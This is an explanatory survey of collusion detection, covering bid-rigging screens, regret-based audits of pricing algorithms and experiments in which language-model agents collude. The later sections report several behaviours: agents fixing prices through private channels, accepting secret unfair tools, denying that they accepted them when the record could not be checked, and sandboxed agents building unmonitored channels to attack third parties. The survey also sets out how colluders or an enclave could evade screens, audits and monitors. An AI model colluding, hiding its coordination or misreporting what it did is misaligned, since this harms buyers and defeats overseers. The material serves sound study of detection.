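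Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), in *Screening for Bid-rigging*, applied several such screens to road-building contracts without any prior information about collusion. They designed the method to detect partial rings, which involve only some of the firms or contracts and so escape many standard tests. Karagök (2024), of the Swiss authority, reports that the results led the authority to open an investigation in the See-Gaster region in April 2013. The investigation had uncovered a cartel by July 2016, and the authority fined eight firms. Of the three studies, this one has the clearest confirmation of guilt.

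Honest firms may also bid close together if their costs are similar. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to allow for this when bids are expensive to prepare. If each bid costs *κ* to prepare, an honest firm must expect to make at least *κ* on a contract it wins, or it wouldn't bid. Suppose it loses a share *ρ* of its auctions by less than *Δ*. By bidding *Δ* lower, it would win those auctions and gain at least *ρ* · *κ* per auction on average, while giving up at most *Δ*. An honest firm therefore shouldn't lose more than a share *Δ*/*κ* of its auctions this narrowly.

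If a bid costs $2,000 to prepare and "narrowly" means by less than $100, the limit is 5%. Preparing a bid for Californian highway work costs roughly this much, between 2.2% and 3.9% of the engineer's estimate for the project. But an AI agent might spend only $50 preparing a bid, which would raise the limit to 200%. No firm could exceed that, so the test would be useless.

### A screen applied to the six suppliers

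Suppose the marketplace records these bids, in thousands of dollars. A, B and C are the ring. For each group of three, the ratio is the gap between its lowest and second-lowest bids, divided by the gap between its second-lowest and highest bids.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | Ratio for A, B, C | Ratio for D, E, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
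| 2 | 85.3 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 89.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 88.5 | 84.6 | 12.7 | 1.1 |

The ring's turn passes from A to B to C. F wins round 3, so C tries again in round 4.

A test of all six bids together would find little. In round 1, the winning bid is $2,300 below the next one, which is less than the $3,400 standard deviation of the losing bids. The difference is this small because E's honest bid partly fills the gap that the ring left. The pattern appears only when the marketplace looks at A, B and C separately. The coefficient of variation is also lower for their bids, at 2.5% to 2.8%, than for those of D, E and F, at 3.7% to 4.8%.

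The marketplace doesn't know which three suppliers to examine, and six suppliers form 20 possible groups of three. If each supplier drew its bid uniformly at random from the same range, a given group would have a ratio above 6 in one round out of seven, and in all four rounds about one time in 2,401. Checking all 20 groups would produce at most about eight false alarms per 1,000 honest markets. Real bids don't follow such a uniform pattern, so the true number could be much higher.

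### Rotation, and checks against known cartels

Taking turns winning contracts is a familiar warning sign of collusion, but honest firms also take turns. A builder that has just won a large job may be too busy to bid low for the next one. A firm may also keep winning the same contract without colluding, because it is nearby and knows the work.

Chassang and Kawai explain a test they developed with Nakabayashi and Ortner, which compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Under competition, luck decides these close auctions, so the two groups should look alike on average. If the narrow winners have much less recent work than the narrow losers, or are much more likely to have held the contract before, someone probably chose the winner.

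They checked the test on school milk auctions in Ohio. Dairies around Cincinnati colluded during most of the 1980s and let each firm keep its existing districts. Near Cincinnati, roughly 80% of firms that narrowly won had held the contract before, compared with about 20% of those that narrowly lost. Elsewhere in Ohio the two figures were about 50% and 43%, and the test correctly found no sign of collusion.

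*A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) applies a similar check to Nippo, a Japanese paving company. Japan's public works ministry awards contracts by a score, the quality of the proposal divided by its price. Narrow winners and narrow losers have almost the same score, and under competition their average prices should match too. In a bidding ring, a firm with a good proposal may have to bid a much higher price to lose to a firm with a weaker proposal.

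In 2012, while Nippo was probably colluding, bidders who narrowly lost in its auctions asked for 3.7% more than the winners. After an investigation began, the difference fell to 0.2%, which could be due to chance. However, the authorities prosecuted Nippo over contracts for a motorway operator, not over the ministry auctions that the study used, where the evidence of collusion came from press reports.

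### How cartels adapt

The main objection to all these screens is that a cartel that knows the test can adjust its bids to pass. Kawai and Nakabayashi tested this directly. They applied two versions of the scoring test to just over 4,000 firms, and 1,143 failed at least one. Up to a third of the failures on the first version could have been false alarms, so they also inspected each firm's bids by eye and kept 240 firms. They estimate that fewer than 2% of those were honest.

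In February 2019 they sent letters to 107 of the 240, chosen at random in groups of firms that often bid together. Each letter explained the test and showed the firm its own suspicious results next to Nippo's.

| | Before the letters | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price asked by narrow losers, firms that got a letter | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Extra price asked by narrow losers, other firms | 1.9% | 1.4% |

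The firms that got letters had mostly stopped failing this version of the test. A difference this large would arise by chance in about 5% of the possible ways to assign the letters. The second version showed no significant effect, and the combined result from both versions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The firms don't seem to have stopped colluding. Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the maximum price. Instead, more losers bid above the maximum, so they could not win and no longer counted as narrow losers. (In two financial scandals, over Nasdaq share prices and the LIBOR interest rate, suspicious conduct stopped soon after newspapers reported it. These letters were private.)

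Kawai and Nakabayashi point out that bidding above the maximum is much like not bidding, which is a well-known sign of collusion. Evading one test can therefore mean failing another, so using several tests together should make collusion harder and less profitable. The experiment supports the first part of this argument better than the second, since winning bids did not fall.

Ortner and colleagues offer evidence from about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier work had found signs of collusion. Close losing bids were rare there, and so were winning bids near the maximum price. A ring trying to pass a test for close bids would produce this pattern, but doing so would leave the gap that Chassang and colleagues' test detects. The evidence is only suggestive, because a ring might leave the same gap to stop its members from cheating.

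A badly chosen screen can even help a cartel. In a simple model without costs, each of *n* members gets 1/*n* of the profit in every round. A member who undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. If *δ* is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round, loyalty pays only if

*δ* ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For a ring of three, the patience threshold is two-thirds. If the authority promises to investigate every firm whenever the winning price changes suddenly, a member that undercuts the ring will trigger an investigation and be fined along with the others. A large enough fine will keep even members too impatient to meet the threshold loyal, so the authority ends up enforcing the cartel's agreement.

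Ortner and colleagues' remedy is to use "safe" tests, which honest firms almost always pass given enough data, whatever their costs or information. A member who leaves the cartel and bids competitively will then pass, so the others can't use the test as a threat. They prove that safe tests do not create new opportunities to collude, and in one example such a test makes collusion impossible for some values of *δ*. An authority can also start with a quick, unreliable screen and investigate only firms that fail a safe test as well. But in their model, a cartel that survives will also almost always pass, so an overseer can't treat a pass as proof of honesty.

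### When an enclave chooses the bids

A ring of builders in the Japanese town of Kumatori came close to what an enclave could do. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner reconstructed its methods from court documents in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2024). Members took turns winning, and a go-between handled much of their communication. On large projects, where cheating was most tempting, the ring told the losers what to bid but kept the winner's bid secret from them.

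Suppose the program tells B and C to bid $96,000 and draws A's bid at random between $86,000 and $96,000. If B cheats by bidding $91,000, it beats A only half the time, but everyone sees the bid afterwards and can punish B. To be sure of beating A, B would have to bid below $86,000 and give up much of the profit. Kawai and colleagues estimate, from a model fitted to the ring's bids, that randomising could raise profits by as much as 56%.

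People are poor at choosing numbers randomly, and a human go-between can leak the winner's bid or testify in court. An enclave can draw bids from exactly the intended distribution and reveal each one only to the member who needs it. If it also holds the members' bidding keys, it no longer needs random bids to stop members from cheating on the deal and can use them to hide the collusion.

The rerun test and the comparison of narrow winners with narrow losers both depend on the ring insisting on a particular winner. An enclave could let chance decide near ties, record who is owed a turn and correct the balance later. It could also give the cover bids a natural spread, without the wide margins that cautious people leave. A ring that did this would probably pass both tests and the one in the table above. The buyer would still pay too much, but showing the overcharge requires a baseline of competitive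 prices.

An enclave also leaves investigators less evidence. The members don't have to meet or exchange messages before each auction, and no go-between keeps notes. The owners do have to agree on the program at the start, and that conversation may be the only one an investigator can find.

### From suspicion to proof

Competition authorities mainly use screens to decide where to look. Ortner and colleagues list Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that use them. Chassang and Kawai wrote in June 2025 that some authorities had become more proactive over the previous two decades, but that many screens still don't provide enough evidence even to open an investigation. New screens continue to appear, such as the one in *Recurrent losers* (2026), which searches published records of Philippine public works for networks of firms that submit cover bids.

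A screen on its own is rarely enough in court. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff can't proceed on conduct merely consistent with collusion, such as simultaneous price rises. The law also punishes agreements to fix prices, but not tacit collusion. Ortner and colleagues believe that failing a safe test would meet the Twombly standard, because honest competition can't explain the failure, but they accept that a formal prosecution needs more than statistics. They cite a Mexican court case that the authorities built with the help of statistical evidence.

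Screens can still justify a search warrant or lead a cartel member to confess in return for leniency. In See-Gaster, the fines came after a three-year investigation.

A marketplace can change its auctions without proof of guilt, but some remedies that work on human rings would be weaker against agents that collude through an enclave. Publishing only the winning bid normally makes it harder for a ring to catch members who cheat, but an enclave that submits the ring's bids already has them all. In Japanese towns where cartels were likely, minimum prices led to lower bids and more entrants, apparently because they limited the price wars that rings use as punishment. They would have less effect on a ring that punishes cheats by taking their deposits, since it doesn't need price wars.

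Scoring proposals on quality as well as price may work better. When Japan's public works ministry began doing this, prices fell, although Chassang and Kawai would have expected them to rise if the bidders had been competing. Ring members could no longer be sure that their designated winner would win, and a program in an enclave can't predict a human judge's score either. The marketplace can also invite more bidders, since the program can't control suppliers outside the ring.

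## Pricing algorithms: testing conduct without reading the code

When a screen finds that human firms bid in a way competition can't explain, it is natural to suspect an agreement. The same finding is weaker evidence of an agreement between pricing programs, because they can keep prices high without one. An overseer could test each seller's conduct instead of looking for an agreement. Computer scientists have developed an audit that does this without the program's code or the terms of a deal, so an enclave doesn't block it.

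### High prices without an agreement

The best-known early evidence is a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices and learns which ones earn the most over time. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts with a period of low prices, then gradually returned to the high ones.

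Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models don't need that training, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests whether they behave the same way. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

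If a unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both. They averaged $1.69 with the reminder and were higher with the profitability instructions, which brought the firms' joint profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers repeated this version with GPT-5.2, and the price averaged $1.79.

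Some of the agents' notes expressed a wish to avoid a price war. To find out whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. (Erasing the agent's other notes may explain part of both effects.)

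They also tested auctions, which are closer to the situation of suppliers A, B and C. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents told in their instructions that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

Results vary more with other models and settings. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first set of instructions and 29% with the reminder about undercutting. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced the overpricing but did not end it. Charging the agents simulated damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random pushed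 them below it.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the information an agent receives can affect prices more than the form of its decisions. The two sellers offered identical goods, so the one with the lower price took the whole market. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that received summaries, and chose a mix of prices to use for the next 25 or 50 periods, let their prices drift down towards cost. In one run, an agent of the first type competed against a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it when it failed to make one. The agent began matching the program's price in period 3, and by period 21 both were charging the maximum price.

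### Regret as a measure of collusion

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the records that a pricing program produces while it is in use. A regulator who reads a neural network's code learns little about how it will behave. A program tested on invented market data might behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

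Their audit measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made with different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The simplest version compares the seller's actual profit with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret is stricter. It allows a separate replacement for each price the seller used, such as "whenever you charged $10, charge $8 instead". If *pₜ* is the price in round *t*, *uₜ*(*p*) the profit that price *p* would have made in that round, and *σ* a rule that gives each price one replacement, calibrated regret over *T* rounds is

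max over *σ* of (1/*T*) · Σ [*uₜ*(*σ*(*pₜ*)) − *uₜ*(*pₜ*)].

Suppose a shop can charge $6, $8 or $10 for a product that costs it $4. Half of all days are quiet, and the shop charges $6 on those days. On busy days, the shop and its only rival both charge $10. The table shows what each price would have earned.

| | $6 | $8 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day (the shop charges $6) | $20 (10 units) | $8 (2 units) | $0 (0 units) |
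| Busy day (the shop charges $10) | $28 (14 units) | $52 (13 units) | $42 (7 units) |

The shop earns $31 a day on average. The best single price, $8, would have earned only $30, so nothing looks wrong by the simpler measure. But if the shop had charged $8 whenever it charged $10, and kept the $6 price on quiet days, it would have earned $36. Its calibrated regret is therefore $5 a day. A competitive seller would earn that extra money by undercutting its rival on busy days, but this shop does not.

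This is why Hartline and colleagues propose low calibrated regret as a standard of non-collusive conduct. A seller that responds as well as it can to its rivals' prices isn't holding back for their benefit. A seller can meet this standard whatever the others do. The standard also lets sellers react alike to the same news, as hotels in a business district do when they charge more during the week. If every seller meets it, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no seller could gain by changing only its own prices.

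### What the auditor needs to know

The auditor needs three records for each round: the price, the quantity sold, and the program's probability of choosing each possible price. The probabilities matter because nobody observes what the shop would have sold at $8 on a day when it charged $10. If the program occasionally picks $8 at random, the auditor can estimate those sales from the days when it did. If $8 had a 5% chance of being chosen, the auditor counts each sale at that price twenty times, to make up for the days when the program chose another price.

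The 2024 version of the test required programs to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. If a program never tries a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as it did at the next lower price the program tried. This overstates the regret, so the seller has to supply the evidence to clear itself.

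The audit may need an enormous amount of data. Let *k* be the number of possible prices, *p̄* the highest price, *r* the regret the auditor tolerates, *π* the lowest probability the program gives to any price it uses, and *α* the accepted chance of error. The audit will reliably pass sellers with regret below *r* and fail those above 2*r* if the number of rounds is at least

2 · log(2*k*²/*α*) · (*k* · *p̄*/*r*)² · (1/*π* + 1)².

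Here the quantity sold in each round runs from 0 to 1. With three prices, a tolerance of 5% of the highest price, a 5% chance of error and probabilities of at least 10%, the formula gives about 5.1 million rounds. That would take two months for a program that changes its price every second, and 14,000 years for a shop that sets one price a day. This number of rounds is always enough, so a real audit might need fewer. Hartline and colleagues accept that the method mainly suits online markets with very frequent sales.

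The auditor may not know the seller's costs either, so it sets a range of plausible costs and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. In the example, a cost of $5.50 would reduce the shop's regret from $5 to 50 cents a day, because the extra sales at $8 would bring in much less profit. A higher cost wouldn't reduce the regret further, because the shop would then have made more profit by charging $8 on quiet days as well. If the auditor can establish that the cost is no more than $4.50, the regret is at least $3.50.

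### Sealed deals under the audit

Any deal that makes members hold a price they could profitably undercut produces regret, even if an enclave hides every term. The calculation counts only the profit from sales, so the $30,000 deposit a member would lose by undercutting does not reduce its regret.

In the supplier auction, the marketplace doesn't need random experiments because it has every bid and can work out who would have won if a supplier had bid differently. In the four rounds used earlier to illustrate bidding screens, supplier A bid $88,000, $85,300, $94,900 and $83,100, and won only the first. If it had cut each bid by 5% while the others bid the same, it would have won three. With costs of $70,000 per contract, its total profit would have risen from $18,000 to about $33,600.

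But the gain disappears if costs are about $78,000. The honest supplier D would also have gained from a 5% cut unless its own costs were about that high. Four rounds are far too few to judge either of them, and even with thousands of rounds the judgment would depend on their costs.

A seller can pass the audit without lying about its costs if the auditor accepts a wide enough range of possible costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers for a million rounds, on a scale where buyers would pay at most 1. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the highest-paying equilibrium was 0.50 and 0.55. The audit estimated one seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but at about 0.003 using a cost of 0.3. A regret limit of 0.006 would therefore catch this seller only if the auditor could rule out the higher cost.

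An enclave makes deceit easier to coordinate. It could assign each member a false cost and have an ordinary pricing program set prices from it, so that each program has low regret at that cost. A regulator could check invoices and wages, but many suppliers also have shared overheads whose allocation can be disputed. The members could also agree to ignore information that would lead them to lower their prices. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge both loopholes and note that human sellers can use them too.

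Suppliers may avoid the audit altogether by dividing up the market, since a supplier that doesn't bid leaves no price to test. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents selling several products divided the market between them.

The audit also has to cover every seller. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where one seller uses a program with low calibrated regret and the other draws its prices from a fixed probability distribution, whatever its rival does. Neither threatens the other, yet prices can end up near the monopoly level and both sellers profit. Hartline and colleagues (2025) reply that the second seller would fail the audit. But if the rule exempts small firms, colluding sellers could give the second role to one of them, and the audit would miss it.

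Some sealed arrangements would pass the audit even if the auditor knew every seller's costs. An enclave could privately recommend a price to each member, choosing only prices that the member would want to charge anyway, given what the recommendation reveals about the others. The recommendations would then form a correlated equilibrium, so no member would have any regret. But such a deal can't raise prices much where sellers offer identical goods. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that each seller's profit is then at most the margin from a single price step, or 10 cents a unit if prices move in steps of 10 cents, so the buyer would lose little.

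### Conduct or agreement

In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful", and an appeals court took the same view in 2015. Judge Stephen Breyer explained in 1988 that a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react. Courts therefore look for an agreement, usually through evidence of communication. Ghaemi argues in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that this standard fits language-model agents badly, because they can coordinate without anyone intending it.

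If A, B and C let one program set their bids, that would be an agreement under this law, but the enclave hides the evidence. A rule about conduct would not require that evidence. Hartline and colleagues suggest making it illegal to use a pricing program that fails the audit, whatever the reason. This also partially answers Breyer's question, since a seller can comply by choosing its most profitable price while taking its rivals' prices as given.

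The main objection is that such a rule punishes programs that aren't colluding. A program may fail because it is bad at finding the best price, or because there is too little data to show that its regret is low. Even some competitive programs might fail. Bichler and colleagues built a simple model of how their more competitive agents adjusted prices, and found that certain sequences of rival prices would leave the model with regret that never fades.

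Hartline and colleagues reply that a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use a program that keeps missing profits. Good alternatives exist, and a firm can usually adapt a sound program to collect the necessary data at a small cost. Buyers also pay the same high price whether it results from a deal or from cautious pricing. This seems a fair answer for a large online seller, but not for a supplier that bids on a hundred contracts a year, because the audit would fail that supplier for lack of data even if its bids were competitive.

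A conduct rule would also catch owners who never wanted high prices. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

### What high prices prove

The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment had no enclave and their owners had no deal, but two agents like them would probably fail the audit. So high prices or high regret don't show that a deal or an enclave exists, though they can justify action against the prices themselves.

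Garra's results suggest how weak the evidence could be. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 markets contain a ring, and that prices are above the competitive level in 18 of those 20. If agents without a deal overprice as often as Garra's did with the first set of instructions, about 745 of the other 980 markets would also have high prices, and only about one high-priced market in 42 would contain a ring. With the reminder about undercutting, the share would rise to about one in 17.

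A regulator could learn more by obtaining copies of the suppliers' agents and running them separately, with the same market information but no connection to each other or to any outside program. If the copies bid the same high prices, no deal is needed to explain them. If the copies bid much lower than the originals, something outside the agents, possibly a program in an enclave, probably influenced the original bids.

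## Experiments with colluding language-model agents

People outside a real collusion ring can't be certain whether a deal exists, so it is hard to tell how often a detector is right. Researchers can get around this by running the agents themselves, choosing which ones receive a private channel or an instruction to collude, and then checking what the detector finds. None of the experiments described here used an enclave. The private channels were ordinary message channels inside a simulation, and the researchers could read them.

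Motwani and colleagues established secret collusion between AI agents as a research problem in 2024. They found that newer models were getting better at hiding messages in ordinary text, and that monitoring and paraphrasing had limits as countermeasures. Most of the later experiments in this section give agents a private channel from the start, a setup closer to that of suppliers A, B and C.

### Whether agents take the opportunity

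*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated auctions in which language models played three buyers and three sellers for eight rounds. Each agent's only goal was to maximise its profit. The agents could message each other through a channel but could also stay silent. Their instructions compared the channel to WhatsApp and didn't suggest a use for it. The price of each trade was the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, so a seller gained 50 cents for every extra dollar it asked, as long as it still found a buyer.

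All 13 models tested, most of them from 2025, used the channel to fix prices in some games. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning, much like A, B and C. OpenAI's o3, one of the models tested, scored the logs for illegality out of 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 51% for o3 itself. When the researchers stopped sellers from messaging each other, some sellers arranged prices with a buyer instead.

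These scores measure what the agents wrote, not how much anyone overpaid, and they depend on o3's judgment of what is illegal. The instructions also described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less careful. The experiment didn't test whether an explicit ban on coordinating prices would have stopped them.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) asked models whether they wanted a secret advantage. Each model was playing one of two games against three other agents. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, claim that they match a target card, and may challenge the previous player's claim. In Cleanup, players compete for apples, which stop growing unless the players keep a shared river clean.

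Each offer was for a tool, either a private channel to one other player or secret hints on strategy. The offer openly described the tool as unfair to the other players, and the agent could refuse without penalty. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them. But those two models often accepted the same tools when a neutral description left out the unfairness, and so did four newer models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested separately.

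| Acceptance rate | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that refuses an openly unfair deal might therefore accept the same deal if someone called it a scheduling service. Warnings had more effect. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the eight larger models among the original twelve accepted at most 16% of the time.

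Accepting an offer doesn't always produce a deal, because a partner has to accept too. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private channel, but only 30% of them led to an alliance. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused.

Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. In 456 reports about secret tools, the models denied their own acceptance 72 times, and in 65 of those cases they kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer couldn't check the record. In that situation Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time and Claude Opus 5 never did. (Claude Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials are not a specific sign of collusion.)

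These experiments all took place in games and simulations, but agents have also created private channels in practice. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Agents that OpenAI had confined to sandboxes exploited a flaw in a package manager to build unmonitored channels, and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties.

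### Colosseum: inferring collusion from actions

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that were supposed to work towards a shared goal. The agents scheduled patients and supplies for hospitals, divided up software tasks or arranged meetings. A formula gave the team's total score and each agent's share of it, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

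They looked for collusion in two ways. GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and scored them from 0 to 5. Separately, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, a one-round version of the measure in the pricing audit, with rewards in place of profits. If *rᵢ*(*x*) is agent *i*'s reward when the team takes the actions *x*, and *x*₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others, its regret is

max over *y* of *rᵢ*(*y*, *x*₋ᵢ) − *rᵢ*(*x*),

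where *y* is any action open to agent *i*.

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose two agents persuade two others to take poor software tasks even though better ones are available. If the first two could each have gained 1 more point by choosing differently, and the other two could each have gained 5 more, the coalition advantage is 4.

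An agent looks suspicious here if its regret is low compared with the rest of the team, whereas in the pricing audit high regret counts against a seller. The measure can also miss harm. If the colluders take the two best tasks, the others may have nothing better to switch to, so their regret would be zero even though they are worse off.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave two team members a private channel alongside the public one and compared the results with runs that had no private channel.

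| | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose message score rose by 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, ordinary instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel, told to maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, even without being told to. The count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If the channel had no effect, and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. At least 15 would rise only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instruction is much clearer. The channel also let the pair communicate more, so any gain may have come from the extra communication rather than from secrecy.

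The agents' messages did not predict their actions well. Across the 19 models, the change in message score and the change in coalition advantage were weakly negatively correlated (−0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with the instruction to favour the pair). Some agents planned to collude but then acted honestly, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious.

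The team's total score could be just as misleading to an overseer who watched nothing else. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared supplies. Nakamura and colleagues told some of these coalitions to benefit themselves while leaving the total unchanged, and others to benefit themselves whatever happened to the total. In both cases, the team's shortfall from the best possible score stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, much like that of an honest team, yet the coalitions usually gained an advantage over the other agents.

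To calculate the coalition advantage, an overseer needs to know which agents might be colluding. Nakamura and colleagues knew because they had chosen the pair. An overseer would have to check every possible pair (15 in a team of six), which adds to the risk of false alarms, as in the bidding screen.

Other detectors also use only what agents write and do. According to Rose and colleagues, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) combines several of these black-box tests. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* applies the same approach to agents with different owners.

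A black-box test can look for statistical dependence between agents. Suppose A and B each bid low in 30% of auctions. If they decided independently, they would both bid low in about nine auctions out of 100. If they take turns, they never both bid low. The chance of independent bidders producing that pattern in 100 independent auctions is about 1 in 12,000. But, as with rotation among honest builders, such a result shows only that the bids are connected.

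### NARCBench: reading the models' activations

Rose and colleagues look inside the models instead. When a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise some property from these numbers. Rose and colleagues trained one to tell colluding agents from honest ones. If *z* is an agent's list of activations and *d* is the direction that best separates the two groups, the agent's score is

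*s* = *z* · *d*.

Collusion involves several agents, so the detector has to combine their scores. One method, Peak Suspicion, uses the highest score in the group. Another, Deception Split, takes the average of the two highest scores in a group of four and subtracts the average of the two lowest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and 0, Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 1.8. Three other methods combine the scores or the activations differently. Rose and colleagues argue that probably no single method is always best, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is.

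The researchers trained the probe on committees of four agents that discuss two options and vote. In the collusion runs, two members have secret instructions and a private channel. In one example, the pair tries to get a liver transplant for a patient favoured by the hospital's largest donor. The researchers discarded runs in which the pair failed to coordinate or to vote as instructed, which left 36 of 50.

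They then tested the detector on seven tasks it had not seen. Six were group tasks, such as approving code with a planted security flaw or pushing an investment committee towards a particular stock. The seventh was blackjack, in which one agent counted cards and covertly passed the count to a partner through remarks at the table.

The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Each figure is for whichever of the five methods did best.

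| Model | Committees | Six new group tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three of the six tasks) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

In blackjack, the probes clearly outperformed a monitor that reads the conversation. The monitor, Claude Sonnet, caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs, even when given examples from the committee task.

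The results on the six new tasks are less impressive than they look, because an overseer wouldn't know in advance which method to use. When Qwen3-32B agents tried to slip flawed code into a software release, Deception Split scored 0.73 but Peak Suspicion scored 0.32, worse than guessing.

A usable detector also needs a low false-positive rate. With Llama-3.1-70B and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion runs on the six new tasks. In the earlier example of 1,000 markets with 20 rings, a detector with these rates would find about eight rings and wrongly flag about ten honest markets. The 1% figure is uncertain because the six tasks include only 36 honest runs. At that sample size, a 1% rate means no false alarms, and the true rate could still be as high as 8%.

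Larger groups made detection harder. With eight Qwen3-32B agents, two of them colluding, the best method scored only 0.64 on the same tasks. Telling the agents they were being evaluated lowered most detection scores slightly. Rose and colleagues also cite later work by Das and colleagues, who found that a probe with a fixed threshold can catch a much smaller share of colluders when they know they are being monitored.

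In all these tests, the researchers told the colluders to collude. A probe might therefore detect the secret instruction rather than the collusion. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the instructions widely. They also trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as it should have.

To study collusion between agents that haven't been told to collude, Rose and colleagues used a setting from Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents check each other's work over ten rounds, but a software bug keeps their messages too short for a proper check, and they sometimes approve the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the judge, judged that the agents had put the coordination into words in only two of those.

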